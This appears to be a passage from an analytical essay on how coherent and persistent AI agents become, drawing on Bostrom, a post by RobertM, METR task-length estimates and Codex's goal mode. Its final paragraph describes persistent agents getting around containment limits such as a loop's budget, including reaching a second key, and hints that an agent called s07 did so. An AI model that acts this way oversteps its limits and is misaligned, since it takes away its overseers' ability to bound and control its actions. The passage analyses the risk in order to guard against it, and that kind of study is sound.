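Each of the three signs can be partly present, so coherence is better treated as a matter of degree. An agent can hold an aim for a minute or a month, and pursue it in one kind of task or in every kind. Bostrom's argument does not depend on perfect consistency. A bookmaker can use an agent's inconsistent beliefs to take its money through a series of bets, but an agent that never meets such a bookmaker may have little reason to make its beliefs consistent.

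A system can become more capable without becoming more coherent in every sense. A commenter on RobertM's post observed that Google is surely more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but less coherent. Another replied that this offers little comfort, because a capable but incoherent agent could still overpower a coherent but weaker one.

Coherence is clearly rising in one respect, though. RobertM points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods, and METR's estimates of up to 27 hours show their progress. An agent has to stay on task and get past obstacles to finish work of that length. Its task comes from the user, as the chess robot's did.

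The scaffold can supply some of an agent's persistence. In Codex's goal mode, the program prompts the model with the objective again at the end of every turn, so even a model with no lasting aims will return to it. Removing that prompt is a way to test where the persistence comes from. If the behaviour stops, examining the model alone would have missed the cause.

As agents become more persistent, some of the limits that contain a loop become less dependable. A loop stops when it reaches its budget, but an agent that has learned to get past obstacles may try to get around the budget too, even if its only goal is to finish its batch of images. An analyst who studies only loops would not think to check whether the agent can reach a second key, but someone who has read Bostrom on resources naturally would. That check would have been useful before s07 started work.
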